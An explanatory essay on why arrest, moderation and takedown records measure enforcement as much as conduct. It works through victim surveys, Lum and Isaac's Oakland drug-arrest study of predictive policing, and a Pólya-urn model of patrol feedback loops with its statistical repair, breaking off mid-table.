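# Arrest, moderation and takedown records as evidence of enforcement rather than conduct

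## How conduct becomes an entry in an enforcement record

An enforcement record is an entry that an institution makes when it acts on a suspected violation of a rule. Police forces make one when they arrest someone or file a victim's complaint, tax offices make one when they correct a return after an audit, and social media companies make one when they take down a post. Officials, journalists and researchers add up the entries and use the totals to describe how people behave, saying for example that burglary fell last year, that one district has more drug dealing than the next, or that bullying is growing on a platform. But these totals also depend on where the institution looked and what its staff recorded. Statisticians and sociologists have argued for almost two centuries about how much that matters.

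Conduct is what people did, whether or not anyone noticed. Recorded deviance is the rule-breaking that appears in enforcement records. Violations that never enter the official record have long been called the dark figure.

The same problem arises in machine learning. A value learner is a system that infers what people want or approve of from data about their behavior. One way to build it is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward a person pursues from their observed choices. Engineers who train a value learner on arrest records, or on posts that survived moderation, give it enforcement-shaped data, meaning data that depends on which conduct somebody policed, punished or removed.

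### From a burglary to an arrest

When residents come home to a broken window and a missing laptop, they decide whether to call the police, and often they don't. The US government's National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of people each year about crimes against them, including those they didn't report. From the answers, *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that the police learned of 41% of burglaries that year. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisal, think the police could do nothing, or consider it too trivial. The share was 75% for stolen cars, and Weis and Wold's encyclopedia article *Statistics* gives the reason that owners have to establish the theft before claiming on their insurance.

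When residents call the police, an officer comes, hears them out, and decides whether there was a crime and whether to write a report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) points out that reporting and recording are separate steps, and incidents can go missing from the record at either one. The paper cites research from Kensington, where the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

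A burglary counts as an offense known to the police once an officer files a report. For an arrest, detectives must also investigate, find a suspect and detain that person. If they fail at any step, the burglary doesn't appear in the arrest statistics. The criminologist Thorsten Sellin held in 1931 that a crime rate loses value as an index with each procedural step away from the crime itself. Weis and Wold therefore treat arrest figures as a measure of crime control, and keep only offenses known to the police as a measure of crime.

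A burglary that a victim reports to the police is a reported incident. A street-corner drug sale has a willing buyer and seller, neither of whom is likely to call the police, so it mostly enters the record as a discovered incident, when an officer goes looking or happens to be nearby. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates the two because police can discover incidents only where they have sent patrols, whereas residents can call from anywhere. If police then use the records to decide where to patrol next, a feedback loop can start. Official totals often combine the two kinds of incident. Under the FBI's older procedures, local agencies made one monthly tabulation of offenses that came from victims, "officers who discover infractions" and other sources.

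### From a post to a removal

On a platform, software takes many of these steps. Suppose a Facebook user publishes a post with photos that mock a classmate, which breaks the company's rule on bullying. A classifier may flag the post before anyone complains, another user may report it, or it may stay up. If the post reaches a reviewer, the reviewer decides whether it breaks the rules and, if so, picks a label for the violation. Each removal gets one label, usually for the most severe standard violated, so a post that breaks two rules is recorded under only one.

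How much a removal adds to enforcement statistics depends on the counting rules. Under the rules in Meta's *Content actioned*, removing a four-photo post counts as five pieces of content on Facebook, one for each photo and one for the post, but as only one on Instagram. If Meta disables the user's whole account, the photos add nothing to the count unless reviewers had acted on them individually. Posts that the software blocks before they appear don't count either. Meta writes that including them would raise the totals for spam and fake accounts, probably by millions a day. Police counting rules look just as arbitrary from outside. The FBI's national statistics count the theft of three items from a shop as one larceny, but an attack on three people as three assaults.

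Meta's *Proactive rate* defines the measure as the percentage of content Meta acted on that the company found before any user reported it. The rate reaches 99% in some categories, but it doesn't measure how much abuse Meta detects, because the denominator contains only content that Meta acted on. If users publish 1,000 abusive posts and Meta removes 99 that its software caught and one that a user reported, the proactive rate is 99%, even though 900 posts stay online and the chance of detection was 10%. Meta notes that the rate leaves out violations it failed to detect.

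### The accounting identity

The burglary and the post obey the same arithmetic. For any population and period,

recorded rate = conduct rate × detection probability × recording probability + false entries

The conduct rate is the number of violations per hundred people or posts. Detection probability is the average chance, across all violations, that the enforcing institution notices a violation through its own search or someone's report. Recording probability is the average chance that its staff act on a detected violation and make an entry. False entries are entries for which no violation occurred, also counted per hundred people. The equation holds by definition as long as each violation yields at most one entry.

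Two hypothetical districts, A and B, each have 10,000 residents. In each district, 10% of residents break a certain rule once in a year, for a total of 1,000 violations. The police detect 20% of the violations in A, where they patrol heavily, and 5% in B. If they record every violation they detect and make no false entries, the year's records contain 200 entries for A and 50 for B, or 2.0% and 0.5% of residents. Someone who had only the records would conclude that A had four times as many violations as B.

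Analyzing these records more carefully would not correct the mistake, because A's recorded rate would still be 2.0% if its conduct rate doubled and its detection probability halved.

| | Conduct in A | Detection in A | Recorded in A | Conduct in B | Detection in B | Recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal conduct | 10% | 20% | 2.0% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Equal detection | 20% | 10% | 2.0% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
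| More conduct in B | 4% | 50% | 2.0% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when data of a given kind, however plentiful, fit many values of it equally well. Ten more years of arrest records would give a very precise estimate of the conduct rate multiplied by the detection rate, but wouldn't determine either rate. Because the police can't detect more than 100% of violations, the records do show that A's conduct rate is at least 2.0%, though it could be anything above that.

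If some entries are false, the recorded rate is no longer a reliable floor for the true rate either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the share of removals that were correct at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta estimates such figures by sampling the content it acted on, as its *Precision* explains. With the same error rate, district A's 2.0% would support a floor of only 1.8%.

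Recording can also change independently of conduct. When the Chicago police department reorganized and made its reporting and recording more efficient, reported crime rose from 57,000 offenses one year to 130,000 the next. Offending is unlikely to have more than doubled in that time. Weis and Wold call the Chicago figures a classic case. Meta describes a case in which several factors change at once. Spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link, Meta finds the link and removes the posts, and the count rises sharply because the spam was both plentiful and easy to detect. After the attack, the count may fall steeply even while detection improves.

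### Quetelet's assumption and its critics

France began to publish national statistics on prosecutions and convictions in the 1820s, and the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet used them in some of the first quantitative studies of crime. He knew that the courts saw only some offenses, but he assumed "a nearly invariable relationship" between the offenses that courts knew of and judged and the unknown total committed, in the passage that Weis and Wold quote. In the terms of the identity, he assumed that detection times recording is the same in every place and year. If that were true, the unknown constant would cancel out of any comparison, and A would have four times the conduct of B. Scholars relied on the assumption well into the twentieth century, until victim surveys showed it was false.

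People still assume, without noticing, that victims report the same share of crimes every year. A *Charlotte Observer* article said that the number of crimes in the city had dropped by 7.1% in a year. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) objects that this follows from police figures only if victims were exactly as likely to report crimes as the year before. National survey estimates suggest that victims reported 57.3% of residential burglaries in 2009 and, by Tapp and Coen's figures, about 41% in 2024. If both estimates are right, the change in reporting alone would have cut recorded burglaries by some 29% with no change in the number of break-ins.

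In the 1960s a group of American sociologists responded to complaints that official statistics measured conduct badly by studying how those statistics were produced. John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel, in *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics* (1963), argued that official rates are products of the agencies that compile them. Police officers, clerks and court staff define, classify and record certain acts as deviant, and a sociologist can study a rate as the outcome of that work instead of discarding it as a poor count of acts. Donald Black's *Production of Crime Rates* (1970) drew on observers' notes of meetings between patrol officers and complainants in three US cities. The probability that officers wrote a report varied with the seriousness of the offense, what the complainant wanted, how close the complainant and suspect were, and how respectfully the complainant treated the police.

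Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, sorted the disputants into "realists", who want data that capture as much of the real crime as possible, and "institutionalists", for whom crime has valid meaning only through an organized, legitimate response to it. Taken strictly, the institutionalist position would remove the conduct rate from the identity. That is hard to accept for a burglary, since the residents' laptop is gone whether or not an officer files a report. It is more plausible for an offense like disorderly conduct, where the officer's judgment largely determines whether there was a violation at all. Biderman and Reiss advised judging any new method of uncovering unrecorded crime more by which events it selects than by how many it adds.

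### Victim surveys, self-reports and random inspection

Separating conduct from detection requires a second measurement made independently of the enforcers, though that measurement will be imperfect too. O'Brien, Shichor and Decker (1980), in *Empirical Comparison of the Validity of UCR (Uniform Crime Reports) and NCS*, observed that nobody knows the "true" crime rate against which to test police figures or surveys, so researchers compare imperfect measures with one another.

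Victim surveys ask people what others did to them and whether the police found out, which gives a direct estimate of the share of offenses the police learn about. If 57.3% of burglaries are reported, a town whose police recorded 1,000 would have had about 1,745, provided that the national share applies locally and the police recorded every complaint. The surveys can't cover homicide, or offenses without a victim to interview. Respondents forget incidents or place them in the wrong half-year. Fewer people also take part now. According to Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, close to 90% of the people selected for the US survey answered it in 1993 and about 49% in 2024. For 2025, Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, give a response rate of 53% among households and 78% among the people in them. Multiplying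 the two gives about 41%.

The survey's estimates also depend on its questionnaire. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, gave half of its sample the old form and half a redesigned one. The estimated rate was 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people with the old form and 28.7 with the new one.

Self-report surveys ask people what they have done, so they can capture offenses that have no victim. In 1947 James Wallerstein and Clement Wyle questioned about 1,500 upper-income, supposedly law-abiding adults, and more than 90% admitted to at least one of 49 crimes. The weak point of these surveys is candor, which researchers can rarely check, but drug use is an exception because it leaves traces in urine and hair. *Comparison of Self-Reported Substance Use with Outcomes of Urine Testing* covers 382 men who have sex with men in Africa. Participants had admitted to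 any recent drug use in only 9.0% of the cases where a urine test showed it. By contrast, *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* cites a study of the US national drug survey which found that most respondents aged 12 to 25 reported their recent use accurately. The tests also miss some drug use. In *Substance use assessment*, a study of 75 people, 53.3% said they used cannabis, but only 42.7% had a positive hair test.

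Random inspection selects cases regardless of suspicion, patrol routes or users' willingness to complain. Auditors examine randomly chosen tax returns, or reviewers read randomly chosen posts, and the share of violations in the sample is an estimate of prevalence, which for posts means the share of all posts (or of all views of posts) that break a rule. The estimate still depends on whether inspectors recognize the violations they see. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's prevalence estimates rose for nudity and graphic violence on both of its platforms, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and changed workflows, which affected how reviewers labeled the samples. Random inspection also requires a file of records to sample from, so it works for tax returns but not for fistfights.

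### Where police figures and surveys agree

Many criminologists think this makes little practical difference for serious, well-reported crimes. In *Are Uniform Crime Reports a valid indicator of the index crimes?*, Gove, Geerken and Hughes (1985) examined the FBI's figures for offenses such as murder, robbery and burglary, and gave "an affirmative answer with minor qualifications" in their subtitle. Weis and Wold find that police records, victim surveys and self-reports disagree about the amount of crime but agree about which crimes are common and which young people offend most.

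Trends give the view some support. *When Choice of Data Matters* compares police and survey figures for 1973 to 2012 and finds similar long-term trends for robbery, burglary and car theft, but not for rape or aggravated assault. For serious violence, the survey trend matched homicide counts better than the police trend did. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) shows violent crime down 9.3% from 2024. The survey rate fell about 10%, from 28.7 to 25.7 per 1,000, but the change was not statistically significant. In *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026), the crime analyst Jeff Asher judges that the two series have largely moved together, though not always.

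Agreement of this sort suggests that the share of those crimes that was detected and recorded stayed roughly level over those years. This supports Quetelet's assumption, though the evidence may not extend to other cases. Michael Hindelang, Travis Hirschi and Joseph Weis gave a self-report questionnaire to 1,600 teenagers and found that self-reported and official delinquency had the same major correlates, except race. They thought the mismatch might come from less valid answers by Black respondents, particularly boys with official records. One of their checks compared answers with those records, which can reveal a recorded offense that a respondent left out but not an offense missing from both sources. Heavier policing of Black teenagers could also produce the mismatch.

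Victim surveys can be used to check police figures only for crimes that have victims. Police learn of robberies and car thefts largely through reports, but they discover almost all the drug possession they record themselves. Possession also has no victim to interview, so the close match between surveys and police figures on car theft is very weak evidence that drug arrests track drug use.

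## Drug arrests in Oakland

Drug offenses usually have no victim to survey, but a second government survey can be used instead. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health asks a large sample of Americans aged 12 and over about their own drug use, whether or not the police noticed it. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) used it to check the drug records of the police in Oakland, California. The paper is about predictive policing, in which software uses past records to forecast where crime will occur so that commanders can send patrols there. Lum and Isaac both worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights violations. Their paper started a public argument with PredPol, one of the largest vendors of predictive policing software.

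### Two maps of one city

A national survey has too few respondents in any one city to map drug use there street by street. Lum and Isaac therefore began with a synthetic population, a list of invented residents whose characteristics and home locations together match the census figures for Oakland. They used the survey to estimate how likely a person of a given description was to have used illicit drugs recently, then applied those probabilities to the invented residents to map expected users on a grid. If the estimated rate was 15% for people of one description, and 40 of them lived in a grid square, they would add six expected users to that square. Isaac's dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), gives the squares as 150 meters on a side. The second map used the same grid and showed the drug arrests in Oakland police records for 2010.

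Drug arrests cluster in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. Those neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The estimated number of drug users mostly follows population density across the city, because the estimated rate of use varies little from place to place.

Some of that evenness comes from the method, which uses national rates to estimate drug use in each square. A square whose residents used far more drugs than similar people elsewhere would still look ordinary. Lum and Isaac concede that national data won't represent local drug use perfectly. But a local difference would have to be very large to account for the arrests. Even if people in the two areas used drugs at five times the rate of everyone else and lived twice as densely, a 20-fold difference in arrests would still need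 another explanation.

### Running PredPol's algorithm

PredPol was one of the few vendors to publish its algorithm in a peer-reviewed journal, so outsiders could run it. The method comes from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. For each grid square it computes

predicted rate on day t = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is a background rate estimated from the square's past crimes, and the sum runs over crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each of those crimes raises the forecast by θω at first, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. The squares with the highest forecasts get extra police attention the next day.

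The formula has no term for patrol hours, so two squares with the same entries on the same dates get the same forecast, even if police patrol one more heavily than the other.

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged places that were already overrepresented in the police records. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races. Low-income households would also have received a disproportionate share of patrols.

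In this run the patrols had no effect on the records, so the software passed on an existing pattern without making it worse. An analyst sticking pins in a map would have sent officers to much the same places. "The algorithm did exactly what we asked," Lum says in Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. It learned the pattern in the police records.

The second simulation assumed that patrols would find additional crime where they were sent. Each day, Lum and Isaac raised the number of observed crimes by 20% in the squares the algorithm had flagged, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. They divided the predicted crime rate in flagged squares by the predicted rate in the others. This ratio rose further and further above the ratio from the original records, as the algorithm assigned a growing share of the city's drug crime to squares it had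 already flagged.

The 20% was an unmeasured assumption about officers who look for arrests while on patrol, so the simulation gives the direction of the feedback but not its size in a real city. Ensign and colleagues later worked out mathematically when such a loop runs away. Oakland did not provide a real test either. The city approved $158,400 over two years for PredPol, but the police department canceled the contract, according to The Appeal's *Setting the record straight on predictive policing and race*.

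### PredPol's objection

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the company didn't forecast drug crime. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, he explained that drug crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers." PredPol relied instead on reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft.

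In Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), Isaac replied that he and Lum had used crime reports whether or not they led to an arrest, and that he considered this data very similar to PredPol's own. They had chosen drug crime because a survey existed against which they could check police records. In his dissertation, Isaac also questions whether PredPol had always avoided predicting drug crime. The company's lobbyist corresponded with the San Francisco police in 2012 and 2013, and listed "drug crime" among the offenses it predicted. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) reports that PredPol's guidance advised against using the system for drug crime, but that there is evidence some jurisdictions did so anyway.

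MacDonald's objection is a reason not to treat the Oakland maps as a record of what PredPol did in its customers' cities. But it doesn't make the drug records more trustworthy, since he excludes them for much the same reason that Lum and Isaac doubt them. Excluding drugs from the forecasts also doesn't prevent extra drug arrests. Officers the software sends to a block because of car thefts can still search people there and find marijuana.

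### Whether respondents told the truth

People may lie about drugs in a survey, but Lum and Isaac argue that drug users have far more reason to hide from the police than from health officials, who can't arrest them. They add that the US Bureau of Justice Statistics has used the survey as a more representative measure of drug use than police reports.

Respondents conceal some use of hard drugs. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes research in Chicago in which hair tests detected considerably more cocaine and heroin use than the same people had admitted. For marijuana, self-reports gave the higher figure, probably because hair tests detect it poorly. But concealment distorts a comparison between districts only if people in one district conceal more. Butcher and colleagues cite evidence that Black respondents may underreport more than white respondents, but judge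 the likely difference too small to explain the disparities they found in marijuana enforcement. Suppose residents of Oakland's two heavily policed areas hid two-thirds of their drug use and everyone else hid none. Correcting for that would triple the estimated drug use in those areas and shrink a 200-fold gap to about 67-fold.

The survey also leaves out people in jail and homeless people outside shelters, who use drugs at higher rates. Burns, Caulkins and colleagues (2013), in *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use*, consider this a minor problem for estimates of cannabis use. It could matter more for heroin or crack.

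### Using, buying and selling

A more serious difficulty is that a count of drug users doesn't measure how often people commit the acts police arrest them for. Nguyen and Reuter estimate that American police made one marijuana arrest for every 3,000 to 6,000 incidents of use between 1982 and 2008. When so few incidents lead to arrest, modest differences in who smokes or buys in public can greatly change the number of arrests.

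Lum and Isaac's map also shows drug users where they live, whereas police record an offense where they find it. If a resident of Rockridge, a mostly white neighborhood, drives to International Boulevard for cocaine and officers arrest him there, the arrest counts toward International Boulevard. A street market can concentrate much of a city's visible drug trade in a few blocks, even if the buyers live all over the city. Some unknown part of the 200-fold gap may therefore reflect where people deal and buy, so the gap can't be used to estimate how unevenly police looked for drug offenses.

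National data confirm that buying habits differ by race. Ramchand, Pacula and Iguchi (2006), in *Racial Differences in Marijuana-Users' Risk of Arrest in the United States*, found that Black buyers were more likely than white buyers to have bought marijuana outdoors (31% against 14%) and to have bought it from a stranger (30% against 9%). Black users also bought more often. Burns and colleagues calculate that Black people made up 13% of cannabis users in 2011 but made 24% of the purchases, close to their 23% share of the drug arrests that users reported. On those figures, buying more often could account for nearly all of the gap between Black people's share of users and their share of arrests.

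Butcher and colleagues tested the same idea against police records, county by county. They divided recorded marijuana incidents by an estimate of conduct to get an enforcement rate, which corresponds to detection multiplied by recording in the accounting identity. The enforcement ratio is the Black rate divided by the white rate, so a ratio of 1 means no disparity. They measured conduct first as days of marijuana use, and then as days on which people bought marijuana in public. The table shows how many of the 2,083 counties had ratios above or below several thresholds for 2017 to 2019.

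| Measure of conduct | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio above 1.25 | Ratio above 2 | Ratio above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of use | 38 | 1,660 | 1,494 | 734 |
| Days of public purchase | 372 | 994 | 574 | 173 |

Changing the measure removes more than half of the large disparities, so visibility matters. Others remain, but many of those estimates are imprecise. Sampling error could account for the ratio above 2 in all but 255 of the 574 counties. For incidents pooled from 2010 to 2019, the ratio was about 3.5 in the street and still 2.5 in homes, where drug use should be hardest to see.

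Differences in selling are the other possible explanation for the racial gap in arrests, since police may care more about dealers than users. Mitchell and Caudy (2013), in *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests*, used a survey that followed almost 9,000 young Americans from 1997 to 2009. Among Black respondents, 16.0% said they had sold drugs or helped to sell them, compared with 22.0% of white respondents. Yet 10.4% of Black respondents reported a drug arrest, compared with 6.8% of white respondents. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of sales they reported.

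Mitchell and Caudy then modeled how the odds of a drug arrest changed as respondents grew older. At 17, Black respondents' odds were about 13% higher than those of white respondents, and by 27 they were 235% higher. About 87% of this widening gap remained after adjusting for drug use, selling, other offenses and residence in an inner-city neighborhood with gangs. They consider the result consistent with racial bias in policing but not proof of it. They had no direct record of where people sold drugs, and "inner-city neighborhood with gangs" is a rough substitute for an open-air market. The study is strong evidence that a greater willingness to sell drugs doesn't explain Black respondents' higher odds of arrest, but it is weaker evidence about how visibly they sold them.

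Two studies of Seattle disagree about whether crime and calls for help explain the city's drug arrests. Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006), in *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, report that Black people made up 64% of those arrested for delivering drugs. They attribute that share to the police department's focus on crack, outdoor sales and racially mixed parts of the city, and found that neither crime rates nor calls for help explained those priorities. Engel, Smith and Cullen (2012), in *Race, Place, and Drug Enforcement*, compared newer arrest data with residents' calls about drugs. They found that Black and Hispanic people were not overrepresented among those arrested relative to the calls, and that arrests were concentrated where calls and reported crimes were.

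Calls to the police are a reasonable guide to where drug dealing bothers the neighbors but a poor guide to who uses drugs, because people rarely report drug use at private gatherings and may be quicker to suspect some people than others. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether the Seattle police had a race-neutral reason for concentrating where they did, but under either account the arrests follow the places and kinds of dealing that drew police attention. A similar dispute about Oakland would depend on how many West Oakland residents were calling about street dealers, which the drug survey does not measure.

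### Offenses with and without a complainant

Comparing arrests over time avoids some of these problems, because a city's drug markets rarely change as fast as its police orders can. Isaac cites research on New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police adopted a strategy of pursuing minor disorder. Public marijuana smoking can hardly have grown 21-fold in nine years. Together with the Oakland maps, this makes a strong case that drug arrest counts can't measure differences in drug use between districts or years.

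The same argument probably applies to other offenses that are recorded mostly when officers discover them, such as drunk driving and public drunkenness. Butcher and colleagues repeated their analysis for both. For drunk driving, the enforcement rate for Black people was more than twice the white rate in 73% of the counties with data. For public drunkenness, the share was 62%.

Isaac told Oakland North that his and Lum's argument was "not specific to drug crime", which is logically correct, since any record depends on detection. But how much detection varies has to be established separately for each offense, and the Oakland data cover only drug crime. Lum and Isaac write that the balance between police decisions and residents' willingness to report is unknown and likely to differ by type of crime. Most burglary and robbery records begin with a victim's report, so the main risk is that some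 communities report less often than others. Extra officers may add little to such records. Isaac cites a 1998 study of 26 large American cities by the economist Steven Levitt, in which 10% more police per resident was associated with only a 1.54% increase in the rate at which victims reported household thefts. If that estimate is typical, extra patrols would drive a much weaker feedback loop in theft reports than in drug arrests.

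## A mathematical model of two districts and one patrol

Lum and Isaac simulated one city with one assumed discovery rate, which can't show where a feedback loop ends up. Ensign and colleagues worked out where it ends up in about the smallest city in which the loop can occur. The city has two districts, A and B, and one police patrol, which visits one district each day.

The force chooses the district at random, in proportion to its records. If 70% of the incidents on record are from A, the patrol has a 70% chance of going to A. This is equivalent to drawing from an urn that starts with one red ball for every incident on record in A and one black ball for every incident on record in B. Each morning, the force draws a ball, sends the patrol to the district of that color, and puts the ball back. If the officers find a crime, the force adds another ball of the same color. Crimes in the other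 district add no balls that day, because no officers are there to see them.

Let *a* be the chance that a day's patrol in A finds a crime, and *b* the same chance in B. Ensign and colleagues assume that these chances match the true crime rates, and that patrols don't deter anyone. Their fix for the feedback loop also requires the police force to know the probability with which it sent the patrol to each district, and to keep that probability above zero.

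### Equal crime rates

Suppose *a* and *b* are equal. Days without a discovery leave the urn unchanged and are equally common in both districts, so we can ignore them. The process is then the urn process that Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease.

With one ball of each color at the start, the chance that the first three discoveries come in the order A, A, B is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The orders A, B, A and B, A, A each have a chance of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The chance of two discoveries in A and one in B is therefore 3/12, or 1/4. The other possible splits (three in A, one in A, none in A) also have a chance of 1/4 each. For any number of discoveries, every split between the districts is equally likely.

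As the discoveries accumulate, A's share of the balls settles down, but the value it settles at is random. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the general result. If the urn starts with *r* red and *s* black balls, the long-run share *x* follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

x^(r − 1) · (1 − x)^(s − 1)

With one ball of each color at the start, this density is flat, so there is a 40% chance that one of two identical districts ends up with more than four-fifths of the patrols. Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation to understand that the limit is random.

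With more balls at the start, chance matters less and the old records determine the outcome. If two equally law-abiding districts start with 609 and 379 incidents on record, the long-run share of patrols in the first averages 61.6%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The share has no tendency to move toward 50%, so the force could patrol for a century without its records showing that the districts are equally law-abiding.

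### Unequal crime rates

Now let *a* be larger than *b*, and let *x* be A's current share of the balls. An average visit adds *xa* balls for A and (1 − *x*)*b* balls for B. A's share rises if A receives more than a fraction *x* of the new balls. The expected surplus is

xa − x[xa + (1 − x)b] = (a − b) · x(1 − x)

This is positive for every share between 0 and 1, so A's share always rises on average. Renlund (2010) proves in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* that A's share converges to 1 from any starting mixture that contains both colors. Even if the crime rate is 11% in A and 10% in B, all patrols go to A in the long run.

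Renlund's proof covers urns that gain a fixed number of balls at each draw, but the number of crimes the patrol finds is random. An argument from Athreya and Karlin, which Pemantle explains, also covers random additions. In this argument, each ball waits a random time and then triggers a visit to its own district, independently of the other balls. Every ball is equally likely to trigger the next visit, so the order of visits follows the same rule as before. The red balls multiply like a population with growth rate *a*, and the black balls like one with growth rate *b*. The faster-growing population eventually makes up nearly the whole urn, however small the difference in growth rates.

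The same argument shows that the shift toward A is slow. With rates of 11% and 10%, the red balls have to multiply 2,048-fold, and the black ones 1,024-fold, before the ratio of red to black doubles. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each color, the average path takes about 1.4 million visits to go from an even split to two-thirds of patrols in A. At one visit a day, that is almost 4,000 years. So for a difference this small, "all patrols end in A" is true in the limit but doesn't predict what happens over a police chief's career. Over that period, the starting balls and the luck of the early draws would matter far more than the difference in rates.

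### Adding residents' reports

Reported incidents add balls for both districts every day, wherever the patrol is. Suppose that residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates, and that the force gives each report *w* times the weight of a discovery. On an average day A gains *xa* + *wa* balls and B gains (1 − *x*)*b* + *wb*. The urn is in balance when A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones, which requires

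(a − b)x² + [w(a + b) − (a − b)]x − wa = 0

For *w* above zero, this equation has a single solution between 0 and 1. The urn converges to that solution by Renlund's theorem, with expected rates in place of fixed additions.

Ensign and colleagues used rates for two areas of Oakland, taken from Lum and Isaac's data: 3.69 crimes a day in the first and 2.82 in the second. (A patrol can now find several crimes a day and add a ball for each.) With equal weights, the equation becomes

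0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0

and its solution is *x* = 0.599. The area with less crime gets 40.1% of the patrols, although it has 43.3% of the crime. The shortfall depends heavily on how much the force counts reports.

| Weight of a report relative to a discovery | Patrols in the lower-crime area |
|---|---|
| 0 (discoveries only) | 0% |
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 1 | 40.1% |
| 10 | 43.0% |
| Share of crime | 43.3% |

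Reports stop the runaway but don't remove all the bias. They also help only to the extent that residents of both areas are equally likely to report a crime. If residents of the lower-crime area were half as likely to report one as residents of the other area, the lower-crime area's share at equal weights would fall from 40.1% to 24.5%.

These figures are for an urn that keeps every ball. In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues gradually removed old balls, much as PredPol's formula gives less weight to older crimes. Removing the same fraction of each color wouldn't move the balance point, but the share would keep fluctuating around it instead of settling.

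### The repair

The urn gives district A too much weight because A has more crimes and the patrol is also there more often to find them. The record should reflect only the difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues correct for the patrol's presence by discarding some discoveries. After each discovery, the force draws another ball, puts it back, and records the new incident only if this ball is the other color. The force therefore discards a larger share of discoveries from the district where the patrol was more likely to be.

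Suppose district A gets 80% of the patrols and both districts have a crime rate of 10%. Over 100 visits, the patrol finds about eight crimes in A and two in B. The force keeps 20% of the crimes found in A and 80% of those found in B, so the record gains 1.6 incidents from each district. A's share of patrols then drifts down from 80% toward 50%, whereas in the original urn model it would have stayed close to 80%.

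With unequal rates, an average visit adds *x*(1 − *x*)*a* balls for A and *x*(1 − *x*)*b* for B. Because *x*(1 − *x*) is the same for both, new balls arrive in the ratio *a* to *b* regardless of where the patrol has been going. A's share of the balls therefore converges to *a*/(*a* + *b*), its true share of the crime.

This is a form of inverse-probability weighting, which counts each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed. The force could also keep all ten discoveries and count each crime in A as 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each crime in B as 1/0.2 = 5, which gives ten for each district. Weighting wastes less data, but discarding works with forecasting software that accepts only whole incidents.

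The two-color rule, which keeps each discovery with the probability that the patrol was elsewhere, has to change when a city has more than two districts. If three districts get 60%, 30% and 10% of the patrols, their discoveries need weights in the ratio 1 to 2 to 6. The rule would keep 40%, 70% and 90% of them, and those rates differ far too little. The force should instead keep each discovery with a probability equal to the smallest patrol share of any district divided by the patrol share of the district where officers made the discovery.

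Banks have the same difficulty with loans, since a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show how a bank can use loans made under an old policy to estimate the profit of a new one. For each applicant who received a loan, it computes

d(y − c) / π₀

where *d* is 1 if the new policy would also lend and 0 if not, *y* is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not, *c* is the cost of lending, and π₀ is the probability with which the old policy granted the loan. Someone whom the old policy accepted one time in ten stands in for ten similar applicants.

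The repair makes the weighted record accurate, but the raw arrest count remains misleading. When patrols are split correctly between the two Oakland areas, the first gets 56.7% of the visits. It also has more crime per visit, so it produces 63% of the discoveries. A journalist who counted arrests would therefore still overstate the difference in crime between the two areas.

It also leaves people in the two areas with unequal chances of arrest for the same act. Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, read Ensign and colleagues as treating patrols in proportion to crime as fair. Elzayn and colleagues instead propose that someone who commits a crime should be equally likely to be caught in every district. With one patrol and two districts, that would mean splitting the visits evenly, regardless of crime rates. An even split would also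 make the raw counts proportional to crime, with no need for weights.

### Simulations with Oakland's numbers

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn, with and without the repair, on the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents and a third chosen at random. They took the starting balls from police records and the daily crime rates from Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use.

| Areas | Incidents on record at the start | First area's share at the start | Correct share |
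|---|---|---|---|
| Highest and second-highest | 609 and 379 | 61.6% | 56.7% |
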